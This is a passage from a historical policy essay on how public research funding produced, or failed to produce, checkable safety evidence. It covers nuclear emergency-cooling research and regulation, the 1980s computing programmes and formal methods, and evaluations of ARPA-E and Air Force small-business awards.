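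The AEC tried to keep the problem quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until two committee members heard about it on a visit to Idaho. Stephen Hanauer, who led the internal review, learned that the Semiscale apparatus was in pieces, with no money to rebuild it, and that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT were about to lose their jobs. "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?" he asked. Seaborg pleaded with the White House budget office for emergency funds and got $2 million, though one of his managers thought $30 million or $40 million was necessary.

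The Washington Post published the story on 26 May 1971. Within four weeks, and before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria that set a limit of 2,300 °F and required manufacturers to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown would be lost. A few plants had to cut their power by 2 to 8 per cent. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried for political reasons, to reassure the public and keep licences moving, and that it failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked the limit as too high, and researchers at Oak Ridge made the same criticism privately and in milder terms. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant near New York refused to rely on the criteria.

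### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The AEC decided to settle the question for all plants at once, in public hearings that opened in January 1972. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages. Semiscale scientists travelled to Washington for them, according to a history from Idaho National Laboratory. The AEC had wanted to keep its experts' disagreement about the interim criteria internal, but the testimony made it public. Newspapers reported allegations that the AEC had harassed employees who argued for stricter standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. *No Undue Risk*, the NRC's official history of safety regulation, leaves open whether the AEC had meddled, but confirms that safety research had to compete for money with more popular development programmes.

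In December 1973 the AEC announced the final rule, which lowered the cladding temperature limit by 100 degrees to 2,200 °F. Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important. Some manufacturers had to make significant changes to their fuel assemblies, and one utility closed an older plant rather than pay for the improvements. HACMS produced stronger evidence about its software than the AEC had about emergency cooling, but military buyers were free to ignore it, while American utilities had to comply with the cladding limit.

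### The split and the LOFT experiments

The hearings strengthened a long-standing argument that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power. President Nixon wanted a separate regulator for a different reason. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he hoped it would license plants faster. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress gave responsibility for licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, where ARPA-E now runs its own reactor programme. The NRC has five commissioners with staggered terms, and no more than three may come from the same party.

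Congress also required the NRC by statute to have a research office devoted only to safety. Light-water research no longer had to compete with the breeder reactor inside one division's budget. LOFT stayed at the energy department's site in Idaho, and its operator, EG&G Idaho, prepared reports for both agencies. The NRC could choose and fund its own research, but it still relied on the facilities and contractors of the department that promoted nuclear power.

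LOFT ran its second large-break test with a nuclear core on 12 May 1979 (Reeder, 1979, *Quick Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3*), more than seven years after the dates Phillips had planned. The NRC's programme consisted of 36 experiments. An international group then paid for eight more between 1983 and 1989, according to the final report of the OECD LOFT Project. Across the two programmes, eleven experiments simulated a large break, six without nuclear heat and five with it.

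The first LOFT tests with nuclear heat were reassuring. Leach and Linebarger's *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* found that water began to rewet the fuel rods across the whole core within five to ten seconds of the break, before the emergency system had started, and limited their temperature. The models had erred on the safe side by overestimating the temperatures, but Leach and Linebarger still wanted the models improved. EG&G Idaho's *LOFT results demonstrate resistance of unpressurized PWR fuel to loss-of-coolant accidents* reported that the fuel was fit to use again after three large-break tests, one of them without nuclear heat.

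Engineers questioned the early cooling because the thermometers on the cladding's surface might have caused some of it by adding area from which heat could escape. The LOFT researchers considered this possible and recommended better measurements. In June 1982 they ran a harsher test, in which a complete pipe break also left the water in the core almost stagnant. The rods got hotter than they would have from the break alone, but none ruptured, and the emergency system brought the reactor back to a stable state. LOFT was a small reactor, with about a thirtieth of the heat output of the Oyster Creek plant that General Electric had sold in 1963. Applying its results to commercial plants still depended on computer models, but researchers had now compared those models with accident tests in a real nuclear core.

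### The 1988 rule

The 1973 rule dealt with uncertainty by requiring pessimistic assumptions. Manufacturers had to assume the worst pipe break and the loss of water during the blowdown, and had to use the rule's own cautious formulas. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a review that found no existing computer program adequate to describe the flow of water in a reactor during an accident. The review also reported that many reactor designers thought the criteria far too cautious. Both could be true, since a bad model can still give a safe answer if the margin is large enough, although nobody then knows how large the margin is.

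The NRC therefore kept two kinds of program, cautious ones for licensing and "best estimate" ones that described the physics as realistically as possible. In 1988 it amended the rule to let utilities use realistic calculations if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The 2,200 °F limit did not change. *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* compiles the research by the NRC and others that supported this approach. The change benefited utilities because a lower calculated temperature can allow a plant to run at higher power. Better evidence had made the rule less restrictive, a possibility that manufacturers had apparently not considered in 1970, when they dismissed safety research as a source of delay.

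### Independence and public pressure

Public pressure explains the cladding limit better than the research office's independence does, because the AEC set the limit in 1973, before the NRC opened in January 1975. The AEC had also increased its research budget substantially after the hearings, while it was still promoting reactors. Its attitude was changing by then, however. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, had told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles.

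The pressure depended on research that the AEC itself had paid for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' report of July 1971 added no new information, according to Walker, but it publicised the Semiscale results and explained them in terms that newspapers and television could use. Critics had more success with licensing boards, one of which held up a plant, than in the courts. According to ELR's summary of *Nader v. NRC* (1975), the judges upheld the AEC's refusal to respond to doubts about the interim criteria by shutting down 20 plants or reducing their power.

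Independence better explains what happened after press coverage declined. The AEC had let LOFT fall behind schedule for years while giving priority to the breeder reactor. Under the NRC, researchers completed 36 experiments, and the work continued long enough to support a rule change 15 years after the hearings. The evidence is limited, because the AEC had already built much of LOFT and enlarged the budget, and a reformed AEC might have finished the job. These histories include no comparable country or agency that shows what would have happened without the split.

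A separate budget also did not ensure that researchers studied the kind of accident that would happen. On 28 March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Like the AEC before it, the NRC had assumed that a loss of coolant would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe. It had given small leaks limited attention before the accident, and it sponsored a series of studies of them afterward.

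## The computing programmes of the 1980s: Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing, Alvey and ESPRIT

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build a new kind of computer. By 1984 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Community had each started a programme, partly for fear of being left behind. Rivalry was the main reason for funding these programmes, at least in Tokyo, London and Brussels, whereas governments had given several reasons for funding reactors. A small part of the money, nearly all of it in Europe, went to software whose behaviour outsiders could check.

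### Japan's project and the responses

The Japanese planned machines with many processors working in parallel, which people would program in logic. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules ("a pump that has lost power has stopped"), and the computer derives what follows from them. Anyone can check the steps of the derivation, but the rules may be wrong. The ministry spent more than 50 billion yen. Its researchers advanced the theory of parallel logic programming, but the project failed commercially because cheaper general-purpose computers had caught up by the time it ended in 1992.

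The American response was DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for a broad base of "machine intelligence technology" that would increase both national security and economic strength. It also promised access to enormous new commercial markets. DARPA asked for $50 million in 1984, rising to $150 million in 1986. The plan's summary puts the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, but its main text puts it at about $500 million. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) gives the eventual cost as $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

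Britain's programme took its name from John Alvey, the head of research at British Telecom, whose committee reported in 1982. According to Stansell's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, battles between government departments and hostility between university and industrial researchers had until then kept Britain from matching its rivals. The programme began in 1983 with a budget of £350 million over five years, £200 million of it from the government and the rest from industry. It funded "pre-competitive" research, which rival firms can share because it comes before any product. A speaker for the programme in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1984) began with Japan and went on to promise large gains in efficiency and productivity. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, set out to explain why a government that preached withdrawal from the market spent money this way.

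ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme for Research in Information Technology, was the largest of the responses. In its first phase, from 1984, the European Community contributed 750 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) and the participants matched it. The Community wanted European firms to have the technology to compete in the 1990s, to work together across borders, and to agree on common standards.

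None of the Western programmes worked very well as a way of beating Japan. In 1990 Fujitsu, which had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a leading partner in Alvey.

### Strategic Computing's three applications

Strategic Computing looked more like a mission than the other programmes, because DARPA tied it to three military systems. DARPA seems to have chosen them largely to win support. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted broad research in computing, which nobody thought Congress would support. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, rewrote the proposal around the three applications, which he also hoped would steer the research. In 1984 the applications were to receive $6 million of the programme's $50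 million.

All three depended on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying a long list of if-then rules. DARPA therefore stated its requirements as numbers of rules and rules per second.

For the Army, DARPA described an autonomous scout vehicle that could cross 50 kilometres of country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, planning its route from a digital map and correcting it using its sensors. DARPA scaled up from laboratory experiments and estimated that navigation would take about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second, so the vehicle had to run rules 70 to 140 times faster. The vision system needed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million. The computing hardware had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

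For the Air Force, DARPA proposed a "pilot's associate" that would take over routine chores in the cockpit and warn of a developing malfunction before the pilot could notice it. Monitoring the power, electrical and hydraulic systems alone might take several thousand rules, running perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible. The associate also had to understand speech in a noisy cockpit. DARPA planned to develop it in stages, with combat pilots trying each stage in a simulator before it flew on a research aircraft.

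The Navy's application was a battle management system for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier. It would guess the enemy's intentions, rank the guesses by likelihood, propose courses of action and simulate their results. Once the commander had chosen a course of action, the system would write the orders and compare events with the simulation. DARPA estimated that the system would need 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, plus another billion for understanding natural language.

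These numbers show whether a computer is fast and small enough for the job, but not how often the vehicle might mistake a shadow for a ditch or the battle system might misjudge an enemy. In the terms of the image classifier described earlier, DARPA specified how quickly *f* had to run but not the error bound *α*. Its eight criteria for choosing applications included a major gain in military capability, a strong "pull" on the technology, and involvement of all three services. One criterion called for tests at a realistic scale, so that performance would not change unexpectedly outside the laboratory, but none set a limit on errors. The simulator trials with pilots came closest to a test by outsiders, and a bad associate would probably have annoyed the pilots, but DARPA's description of the trials didn't say what result would count as failure.

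Expert systems could "explain" their conclusions by showing which rules they had used, and DARPA's battle system would give reasons for its ranking of enemy intentions. A commander with enough time could catch a bad rule this way, but DARPA justified the programme by arguing that battles now moved too fast for staffs to keep up.

DARPA changed its Strategic Computing plan when it slipped. *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, reports that the goals changed repeatedly, that officials tried at least eight management schemes, and that after about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a government-wide effort on supercomputers and networks. Still, the reviewer thought it misleading to call the programme a failure. A heading in the history itself, *Strategic Computing*, suggests one cause of the trouble, "The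 Tyranny of the Demonstration". The autonomous vehicle and the pilot's associate did not become the integrated systems DARPA had wanted, though researchers built on the separate parts for decades.

DART, a more modest DARPA-backed tool, did better. The US military introduced it in 1991 to schedule the transport of troops and supplies, and by one widely repeated estimate it had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Its output was also easier to check than a guess about an enemy's intentions, which nobody can confirm until the enemy acts. A planner can look at a schedule and see, for example, whether it puts two loads on one ship.

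### The reliability objections

The best-known critics of Strategic Computing were computer scientists. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started in 1981. CPSR's members debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work, and its first president, Brian Smith, favoured the technical argument.

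Smith made that argument with Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman in an assessment reprinted in Computers and People (1985). They objected to automating decisions in critical situations, not to the underlying research or to military projects as such. Any computer system, they argued, can respond properly only to a limited range of events, while people cope with the unexpected by drawing on a huge store of experience. Someone giving a friend directions, for example, doesn't need to explain what to do about a fallen tree. They wrote that expert systems had less common sense than a small child, yet DARPA proposed to use them in war because war is unpredictable.

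Their evidence came from America's missile warning system, which regularly raised false alarms. The causes included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip that put random numbers into a message about incoming missiles, and an operator who loaded a training tape on the wrong drive. In each case, people had enough time to use their judgement and intervene.

How far this objection applies to Strategic Computing depends on how much of the decision a machine would take. In the Navy's system the commander still chose the course of action, and DARPA's main example for the vehicle was reconnaissance, although it listed weapons delivery as a possible use. The objection is much stronger against missile defence, where DARPA expected that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". Missile defence belonged to a separate programme, President Reagan's Strategic Defense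 Initiative, but DARPA used it in the plan to show why the new computers were necessary.

DARPA had already made its own case about reliability, using a radar as its example. An enemy who owned the same model of radar sent in aircraft in groups of four, which split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers at home needed several days to reprogram it. DARPA argued that people could change an expert system's rules much faster, so it would adapt where ordinary software failed. This is a fair answer about repair, but the system would still have to fail before anyone knew which rule to add, and CPSR was concerned about that first failure.

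Cooper was blunter at a Senate hearing in April 1984, some months before the assessment appeared. The hearing was about lasers in space, which would have to fire so quickly that a computer might make the decision. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the programme.

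Many computer scientists sided with DARPA, including some of the CPSR founders' colleagues at Xerox. Stefik (1985), in *Strategic computing at DARPA*, found the programme ambitious and perhaps overscheduled, but "basically sound". The argument stayed theoretical because CPSR had no access to the systems and no budget for testing them, and DARPA had set no error rate to test them against.

### Formal methods in Alvey and ESPRIT

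Alvey had four parts: microelectronics, knowledge-based systems, human-machine interfaces and software engineering. By October 1985, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1985), the government expected to spend £40 million, a fifth of its contribution, on about 85 software engineering projects, none of them specifically for defence.

Researchers rather than ministers gave formal methods a prominent place in Alvey's software engineering work. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) traces this emphasis to Rob Witty, the deputy head of software engineering. He had earlier helped to run a research council programme on distributed computing, which since 1977 had funded work on specifying and verifying parallel systems. Fear of Japanese competition led the government to provide a large budget, and people who already cared about proof decided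 how to spend some of it. Jones and Thomas both took part in these events, so they may give the field more credit than an outsider would. Cliff Jones was at Manchester University, and Martyn Thomas co-founded Praxis, a software company that sold formal methods.

Formal methods in the 1980s usually meant precise specification, with or without proof. Tony Hoare had proposed the basic notation in 1969:

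{*P*} *S* {*Q*}

If condition *P* holds before program *S* runs, and *S* finishes, then *Q* holds afterwards. For a reactor's shutdown software, *P* might be that four sensors are reporting, and *Q* that the program has ordered a shutdown if two or more of them read above the limit. VDM and Z, the two notations that British firms used most, let engineers write such conditions for a whole system, but few tools existed for showing that the code satisfied them.

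Alvey's largest software engineering project, IPSE 2.5, had a budget of £5.5 million and brought together ICL, Praxis, Manchester University and others. It nearly collapsed at the start, when companies in the planned consortium turned out to be merging. The Manchester team and a government laboratory produced Mural, a proof assistant, and licensed it to the Atomic Energy Establishment at Winfrith. Alvey also paid for a handbook on which notation suits which kind of problem. Both were useful for verification, but producing a verified product would have taken much more work.

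European funding had a longer chain of effects. The Commission paid for experts on VDM to meet in Brussels, and their first symposium, in 1987, grew into a conference series that still runs. It also paid for a common interface for programming tools to be specified in an extended version of VDM. Two engineers brought that contract to Praxis, which later used the same notation to specify CDIS, an information system for controllers handling aircraft at London's five airports. Later European programmes also funded verification tools and tried them out with companies such as Bosch and SAP.

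From 1989 ESPRIT supported a more ambitious project, ProCoS, short for "Provably Correct Systems". Universities in Britain, Denmark and Germany tried to connect the proofs for each layer of a system, from its requirements through the program and the compiler to the hardware. One of its examples was a gas burner that must not leak for more than a twentieth of the time in any period of a minute or longer. Write *ℓ* for the length of the period in seconds and *L* for the total time leaking within it. The requirement is

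*L* ≤ *ℓ*/20 whenever *ℓ* ≥ 60.

The designers chose two simpler rules that a controller can enforce directly: stop every leak within one second, and leave at least 30 seconds between leaks. A period of *ℓ* seconds then contains at most *ℓ*/30 + 1 leaks of at most one second each, so *L* ≤ *ℓ*/30 + 1, which is no more than *ℓ*/20 when *ℓ* ≥ 60. The proof does not cover a valve that sticks open, because that breaks the first rule. Zhou, Hoare and Ravn published a logic for such arguments in 1991, and it became a standard topic in research on timed systems. ProCoS's output was mostly theory of this kind.

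### Who wanted the proofs

The strongest demand for verification in Britain came from a regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. Sizewell B was the first British nuclear power station with a programmable system for shutting down its reactor. Westinghouse had written the software, about 100,000 lines, without a formal specification, and the Inspectorate decided that it had to be formally verified.

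Engineers in Britain translated Westinghouse's design documents into mathematics by hand, then used MALPAS, an analysis tool, to compare the code with the result. The work ran from January 1989 to 1993 and occupied more than 80 people at its peak. It cost £7 million, or about £70 a line, for a verification that Jones and Thomas call partial. Nuclear Electric, the station's owner, blamed the cost mainly on the translation and concluded that designers should plan for such reviews from the start. MALPAS had come out of a military research laboratory, which declassified the underlying work in the 1970s. The tool therefore came from defence research and the reason to use it came from a licensing authority, not from Alvey or ESPRIT.

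Commercial buyers were less interested. Praxis (1987) told its shareholders that demand was growing, citing IBM and Rolls-Royce and Associates, which was issuing specifications in mathematical notation. But annual reports are written to encourage investors, and the company's later experience was mixed. Jones and Thomas recall that customers were nervous about formal methods, partly because a project needs a lot of work before it shows any benefit. IBM had hired Oxford University to help specify CICS, its transaction-processing software, in Z. The company found more errors early and fewer overall, and the two partners won a Queen's Award in 1992. When some of the participants met in 2011, they found little trace of Z at the IBM laboratory. Z's supporters had moved on, and some managers had never liked it.

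CDIS is the best example of what a willing supplier could do. Praxis wrote a formal specification while it was still bidding, to find out what the customer, National Air Traffic Services (NATS), meant by its requirements. It sent over 100 requests for clarification as a result, and became confident enough to promise free repair of major faults for five years. The system failed so rarely that NATS later asked Praxis to retrain staff to restart it. Praxis also opened its code and records to two academic researchers, who concluded, with many reservations, that formal methods can help to produce very reliable code. NATS had not asked Praxis to use formal methods. When it considered a later system with formal proofs, someone at a meeting that Thomas attended objected that the aviation regulator might then always require such strong evidence.

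By then, standards were starting to create demand for formal methods. Bowen and Stavridou (1992) found many current and draft standards for safety-critical systems and compared their recommendations on formal methods. The Ministry of Defence went further and, in an interim standard of 1991, required formal specification and verification of safety-critical software in the equipment it bought.

The Department of Trade and Industry, one of Alvey's funders, later ran a research programme on safety-critical systems jointly with the research council. The programme's most lasting result may be the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which the two bodies sponsored from 1991. The club aimed to make developers more aware of safety and to spread safety techniques between industries, and it still organises a yearly symposium. Funders mainly need to raise awareness where buyers are not yet asking for safety,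 so the club's aims suggest that demand for it outside defence and nuclear power was still low.

### When money justified by competition bought verification

In these programmes, competitiveness funding went to verification when officials saw unreliable software as a weakness of national industry and the people allocating grants already knew how to address the problem. Alvey met both conditions. British universities had been strong in formal methods for years, and a country without that background might have spent the same £40 million on faster ways of writing code. Japan's rivalry with the West created the budget for Mural, but seems very unlikely to have done so without the earlier research council programme.

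Mission-oriented funding did not lead to verification when the funder had promised impressive demonstrations. DARPA needed Congress to see a vehicle drive itself, and every delay made that more urgent. Its Strategic Computing programme was also the most mission-like of the four, with named systems and a military user for each. Evidently, naming a problem does not lead to checkable results unless the funder also says how often the solution may fail. DARPA wrote that requirement into the call for HACMS thirty years later. The labels "mission" and "competitiveness" do not reliably separate the programmes either. *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989), by Alvey's official evaluators, classes the programme as a mission, although Britain had justified it by Japanese competition.

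Alvey and ESPRIT funded notations, tools and training, but had much less influence on whether anyone used them. In *Look Back in Alvey*, the programme's director, Brian Oakley, later argued that research support alone cannot build a high-technology industry, though Alvey had improved collaboration and trained many specialists. A government committee had already asked in 1986 for $800 million for further research and $700 million for putting the results to use, according to Stansell in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*. The government did not fund a programme on that scale, so the use of verified software depended on the few customers and regulators who insisted on it.

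## ARPA-E and US Air Force awards: measured effects of funding design

Historians of Alvey and Strategic Computing can describe what a government paid for, but they cannot observe what the same researchers would have done without the money. Economists have come closer to observing this for ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, and for the US Air Force's awards to small firms. Both agencies kept detailed records of how they chose projects, and the Air Force kept the scores of the firms it rejected. The economists counted patents, private investment and later contracts. They did not measure whether the resulting technology was safe, so their findings bear on safety only indirectly, by showing how firms and scientists respond to a funding call.

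### Quarterly reviews at ARPA-E

ARPA-E runs focused programmes, whose calls set measurable goals for one technology, and roughly every three years it also issues an open call for any good idea about energy. Each winning team then negotiates its own milestones with the programme manager. Congress ordered an outside review of the agency after six years, which the National Academies published as *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). According to its chapter on management, *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, the average award was $2.3 million and the largest was $9.1 million, for projects planned to last six months to four years.

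Every quarter, the team reports its data and meets the manager, who rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. Managers rate technical progress, cost, schedule and, since 2015, progress towards a market. Safety is not rated separately, so it counts only if a team's technical milestones include it.

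When a team misses a milestone, the manager tries to work out what the team has learned. Suppose a battery was supposed to last 500 charges by June but lasted 300. The manager might allow another six months, lower the target to 400, or drop the target and let the team try another material. If the team had reached 500 easily, the manager might raise the next target.

ARPA-E managers rarely stop a project, although the conference report on the 2007 law, quoted in the National Academies' *Overview of ARPA-E*, told the director to end or restructure failing ones quickly. Of the 440 completed projects that the reviewers analysed, ARPA-E ended 25 (about 6 per cent) early. On average, it added $0.2 million and half a year to a project. Managers created or deleted at least one milestone in 45 per cent of projects. They gave a red rating in only 7 per cent of project quarters, and about a third of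 red projects improved by the next quarter. The threat of termination may still have made teams work faster.

The reviewers took these figures from an analysis by two consultants, Goldstein and Kearney, who later published their own study. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020) found that staff changed timelines most often and reacted more strongly to poor results than to good ones. Projects that staff had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This does not show that cutting does harm, because managers cut projects that were already struggling. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management can make mission-oriented funding more productive when the funder also accepts high risk at the start. In a later paper, they found that managers favoured proposals on which outside reviewers disagreed, and that this did not significantly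 reduce short-term performance.

For safety, this flexibility carries the same risk as redefining a mission along the way. If a manager lowered the temperature that a battery had to withstand without catching fire, outsiders might never find out. ARPA-E's database listed the milestones that managers created or deleted, but did not separately flag those whose numerical targets they had changed. The committee also noted that studying the effect of these changes would require a detailed record of why managers had made them.

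### Safer batteries and "walkaway" reactors

ARPA-E asked for both safety and low cost in two of its focused programmes. One was RANGE, a programme for electric-car batteries, under which it pledged $36 million to 22 projects, according to Electric Cars Report's *ARPA-E Pledges $36M for Advance EV Storage* (2013). Electronic Design's *Research sponsored by ARPA-E seeks next generation EV power technology* describes the agency's aim as improving driving range, cost and safety by designing the whole energy storage system to be robust.

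These goals fit together because of how batteries fail. Most lithium-ion cells contain a flammable liquid. If a crash or an internal fault overheats one cell, its chemicals react and release more heat, which can set off the neighbouring cells. Carmakers therefore surround the cells with cooling equipment, sensors and armour, all of which add weight. If *e* is the energy stored per kilogram of cells and *s* is the cells' share of the battery pack's weight, the pack stores

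*e* × *s*

per kilogram. With 200 watt-hours per kilogram of cells and a share of 60 per cent, the pack stores 120. If the cells cannot burn and engineers can remove enough protection to raise the share to 80 per cent, the pack stores 160, a third more, with no improvement in the cells' capacity. A carmaker would pay for that even if its customers never thought about fires. But it would also be tempted to remove the protection before anyone had shown that the cells were safe, so someone would still have to test the finished pack by heating, crushing and short-circuiting it.

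ARPA-E announced MEITNER, its programme for advanced reactors, in October 2017. According to World Nuclear News' *US funding for advanced reactor enabling technologies*, the agency wanted "walkaway" safe operation, extremely low construction costs and much shorter building times. A walkaway safe reactor stays cool after its operators leave. This is difficult because radioactive decay still produces roughly half a per cent of full power a day after shutdown. In a plant with a thermal power of 1,000 megawatts, that is about 5 megawatts, which the design has to remove by natural circulation of air, water or another coolant, without electric pumps.

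"Walkaway" becomes a verifiable safety property only when someone adds a period and a list of accidents. Write *T*(*t*) for the highest fuel temperature at time *t* after the accident starts, *T*ₘₐₓ for the limit, and *τ* for the period during which nobody acts. The claim is then

*T*(*t*) ≤ *T*ₘₐₓ for all *t* from 0 to *τ*,

for every accident on the list. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor, which the NRC had certified before MEITNER began, to keep itself cool for 72 hours without operators or outside power. A new design would need a longer *τ*, a longer list of accidents or a lower cost to improve on it.

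In June 2018 the Department of Energy awarded up to $24 million to ten MEITNER projects (Martin, 2018, *New DoE ARPA-E program awards $24 million to 10 advanced nuclear reactor*). The teams could use the department's modelling and simulation tools (Environmental Protection, 2018, *DOE Funding Projects to Support Advanced Nuclear Plant Designs*). The awards averaged at most $2.4 million, too little to build a test reactor, so any claim that a whole plant was walkaway safe would have rested on calculations. The Semiscale tests had shown that calculations can be badly wrong until they are checked against an experiment. An outside check on the whole plant would come later, when a developer applied to the NRC for a licence.

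The government gave more than one reason for MEITNER. ARPA-E's acting director, Eric Rohlfing, spoke of "safer and less expensive plants", while Rick Perry, the energy secretary, said that ARPA-E's technologies helped the country keep its competitive edge. Supporters still defend the agency's budget largely on grounds of competitiveness. AAU (2026), an association of American research universities, called strong support for ARPA-E crucial to winning "the global technology race". Pursuing competitiveness need not have weakened the safety goal, because the same design features could serve both. A reactor that needs no quick human response also needs fewer staff, and the department wanted MEITNER's designs to run autonomously. The two goals would conflict if a team found a cheaper design that was slightly less safe, and the manager would have to decide whether to change the milestone.

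### What the ARPA-E evaluations counted

The 2017 review judged ARPA-E mainly by what happened to its projects afterwards. According to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*, a quarter of projects or teams had received follow-on funding, half had published in peer-reviewed journals and 13 per cent had obtained patents. The panel was frustrated at having to judge the agency before most results were in. Some results had reached other parts of government, such as the Department of Energy's fossil fuel office, which took up three of the 15 projects in a 2010 programme on capturing carbon dioxide from power stations. These counts do not show whether a RANGE battery fails without catching fire, or how long a MEITNER reactor could run unattended.

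The stage of the research partly explains this. ARPA-E mainly funded projects at technology readiness levels 2 to 4, which range from a concept to a component that works in a laboratory. Safety often depends on the complete system, which does not exist at that stage. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the ARPA model suits young technologies in fields where other funders and companies work inefficiently. A team at that stage can invent a component that makes safety easier to achieve, or a better way to test safety, but someone else usually has to show that the finished product is safe.

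Other evaluators compared ARPA-E's firms with similar firms that received no award. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017), from the think tank Atkinson founded, reported that ARPA-E's firms raised more private capital than other clean-energy start-ups. ITIF wanted to rebut the Trump administration's claim that private investors would take over if Congress closed the agency. The comparison is weak evidence that the awards helped, because ARPA-E picks firms that already look promising.

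In 2020 Anna Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger, Erin Baker and Laura Díaz Anadón published a stricter comparison in Nature Energy. They followed 25 start-ups that received ARPA-E money in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, firms funded by a related government programme, and other clean-technology firms. The ARPA-E firms patented more than every comparison group. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-technology start-ups. With only 25 ARPA-E firms, the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected in Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* that the study had left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had paid for. Goldstein drew a more favourable lesson, that high-risk projects need not do worse than safer ones.

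A new National Academies review is examining the benefits to users of ARPA-E's technologies and the agency's methods for evaluating itself. It also covers SCALEUP, a programme that helps turn prototypes into products that companies can deploy. Evaluators could test the safety of a working product.

### Narrow and open calls at the Air Force

The strongest evidence about the wording of funding calls comes from the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). Congress created SBIR in 1982 to strengthen American high technology and support small firms, which makes it a competitiveness programme, although the Air Force is also a potential buyer of what it funds.

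The Air Force traditionally told firms exactly what it wanted. One call asked for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft, and another for a way to "measure the health" of certain electrical materials. From May 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the service might need. A firm received about $50,000 for three months in an open competition and $150,000 for nine months in a conventional one. In both, the firm first had to deliver a feasibility study.

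Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, estimated what winning each kind of award did for a firm. Three officials scored every proposal independently for its technology, its team and its commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and paid for as many of the best proposals as its budget allowed. A firm just above the cutoff is very similar to a firm just below it, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

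*Y* = *α* + *β*₁ · Award + *β*₂ · (Award × Open) + controls,

where *Y* is an outcome such as a later military contract. Award is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and Open is 1 for open competitions. Winning a conventional award changes the chance of the outcome by *β*₁, and winning an open award changes it by *β*₁ + *β*₂. For military contracts outside SBIR, *β*₁ was −8.6 percentage points and *β*₂ was 20, so an open award raised the chance by 11.4 points. That is a large effect, since only about one firm in six received such a contract.

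The sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

| Outcome after the award | Conventional award | Open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | no significant effect | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital investment | no effect | about +12 points |
| Any patent | lower, weakly significant | +8.9 points |
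| Highly original patent | no effect | +7 points |
| More SBIR awards | higher, weakly significant | no effect |

Conventional awards mainly helped firms win more conventional awards. Howell and colleagues attribute the better results of open awards to firms that offered the military technology it had not known it could use. Many of these firms were already developing products for private customers, and a small award let them show investors that a very large buyer was interested. Anduril, a start-up that makes military drones and software, won an open award in 2019 and had at least $756 million in government contracts by the end of 2023.

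Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from Silicon Valley, which could have explained the difference. But among 507 firms that had applied to the conventional programme before applying to the open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. Conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, hidden differences between firms could account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital.

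Howell and colleagues advise some caution about the size of the effects because the estimates are imprecise. Their independence was also limited, since Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research. The regression discontinuity design is still much stronger than comparing winners with firms in general.

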